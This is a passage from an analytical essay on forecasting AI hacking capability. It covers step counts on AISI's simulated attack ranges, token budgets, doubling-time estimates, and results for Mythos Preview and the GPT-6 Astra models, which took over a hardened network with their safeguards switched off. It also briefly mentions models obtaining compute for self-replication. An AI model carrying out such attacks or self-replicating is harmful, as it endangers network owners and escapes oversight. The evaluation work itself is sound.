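A fair comparison needs a line for 100 million tokens. GPT-4o had no runs that long, but it had stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its average would probably have stayed near 1.7. The table assumes this and adds a second kind of curve, in which the number of steps grows by a constant percentage each month.

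| Forecast from GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 | Average steps in April 2026 | Average reaches 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10 million tokens | 10.7 | March 2030 |
| Constant percentage growth, 10 million tokens | 11.9 | February 2027 |
| Straight line, 100 million tokens | 17.6 | October 2027 |
| Constant percentage growth, 100 million tokens | 20.5 | July 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens | 22 (observed) | |

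At the same budget, the straight-line forecast was 4.4 steps too low. It would have reached 22 steps in September 2026, more than five months after Mythos Preview did. A forecast of constant percentage growth was much closer, but two points are too few to tell which curve is right, and percentage growth can't continue for long on a test with a maximum of 32 steps.

The token budget matters as much as the trend over time. Ten times as many tokens gave Opus 4.6 about 6 extra steps, which is as much as the trend line for 10-million-token runs gains in 14 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run with the larger budget cost roughly $85. Anyone willing to pay that could reach a capability more than a year earlier than forecast, so an estimate of lead time means little unless it specifies the budget.

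The average is also a poor guide to when the first complete attack will happen. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs, even though its average was still ten steps short of that. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed. A forecaster who waited for the average to approach 32 would have predicted the first complete attack too late.

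Runs apparently tended to stop at particular obstacles. If all steps were equally reliable, a model averaging 16 steps would finish the whole attack in about one run in five, yet no run before Mythos Preview got past step 22. The later steps would also take an expert about three times as long each: of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, about 6 would go to the 22 steps completed in the best early run and 8 to the last ten. A forecaster who knew this might have expected progress to slow near the end, and would have been further off than the straight-line forecast.

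### Doubling times and their revisions

AISI made its own forecasts from a different measure, the time horizon. It estimated how long each narrow task would take a human expert, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

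Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, takes about five and a half doublings, or 44 months at the first of these rates and 26 at the second. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time at hacking, so the comparison exaggerates the jump, but progress was still faster than either rate predicted.

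AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on individual models. Leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks, a related but broader skill, gave a similar 4.2 months. These checks show that the past trend was real, but not that the next model will follow it. A forecaster who treated the 4.1 to 5.0 month range as the uncertainty about the future would have been badly overconfident.

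Epoch AI's June 2026 review also estimated how many months ahead of the trend since early 2025 each model was, using an index that combined about fifteen benchmarks. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months).

The straight line for 100 million tokens was wrong by a similar amount, but this isn't independent confirmation because the index includes AISI's ranges, which were among the tests with the biggest jumps. AISI's average of 22 steps also comes from an earlier checkpoint, while Epoch AI's 7 months refers to the stronger one. Epoch AI considered an early version of Mythos Preview close to GPT-5.5.

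Epoch AI also separated two components an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and working out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. It is less certain that it was much better at finding them, because companies also spent far more on searching once they had access to it. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, a warning based on recognising flaws would have flagged many models that could do little to exploit them. But recognising a flaw when shown the relevant code is easier than searching a whole program for it, so a harder test of the same component might have raised fewer false alarms.

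### Steps in a test and skills learned in training

Step 12 of the simulated attack needs the access that step 11 provides. A model that gets stuck at step 11 scores 10 even if it has every skill that steps 12 to 32 require. If its successor can complete step 11 and finishes the attack, the score jumps from 10 to 32. The jump would look like 22 new skills, even though the developers might have added only one.

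A step count can miss components that a model already has. This may explain part of the jump to Mythos Preview, whose unsuccessful runs went only slightly further than those of Opus 4.6.

Step counts don't show the order of learning either. GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 are finished models from different companies, trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't show what a single model learns first. Similarly, models are better at obtaining computing power for self-replication than at keeping access to it, but that doesn't mean they had to learn to obtain it first. The simplified model of induction heads showed that a network doesn't have to learn parts in the order it uses them.

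GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI points out that you can't tell from the step counts whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going. One way to find out would be to start the model at the step where it stopped. If it succeeded from there, it had the skill and had failed for some other reason, such as losing track of its plan.

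AISI has scored the stages of another range separately. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. Such scores can reveal a skill that a run from the beginning would not test because the model fails at an earlier stage.

Models that score equally on separate skills can still differ in how well they carry out a full attack. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but the result is what one would expect if long attacks need something that separate tasks don't measure.

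*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in Irregular's "Atomic" suite at least once, but it averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, which requires complete multi-step attacks. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench.

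Irregular's results are also a reason for caution in ranking skills by how hard they seem to people. On a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of those rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. Anyone who expected a model to master the medium challenges before it could solve hard ones would have predicted success on the hard ones too late.

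In AISI's data, the hardest narrow tasks come closest to providing a lead time. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and the first complete run of The Last Ones came in April 2026. An alarm triggered by the first expert-level success would therefore have given at most about a year's warning. This is only one case, and the threshold was chosen afterwards, so it can't show how often expert-level success on separate tasks would be a false alarm, with no model able to carry out the whole attack soon after.

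### A harder range that models solved at the first attempt

Warnings that AI attackers were unreliable were still reasonable in mid-2026. *AgentCyberRange*, a set of tests published that June, found that leading systems could exploit real weaknesses and advance through company-like networks, but it describes them as far from reliable over a complete attack. Their results varied greatly between runs, they struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and they left signs that defenders could detect.

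Less than six months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

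AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing.

Scores for complete attacks jumped without warning from zero to 100% between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs may have contained partial progress that a finer score would have shown. Such a score is harder to design for this range because it has no planted route whose completed steps testers can count, and different runs can succeed through different sequences of steps.

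Both Astra models also treated the network as a research problem, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. A forecaster who had derived the components of an attack from The Last Ones could easily have left this one out, because known techniques are enough to follow a planted route. Earlier models may have had some of this ability without needing to use it, so it is hard to say when it appeared. AISI also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its predecessor.

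GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, so only measures such as time and cost can distinguish them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Even this test left out parts of a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and although it had automated protection, no person or AI system responded to alarms. Zorz reports that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could get into a well-defended network from outside or avoid detection by an active security team, two necessary components of a complete attack.

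In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others with a foothold inside it, so that testers can tell whether a model failed because it couldn't break in or because it couldn't go further once inside.
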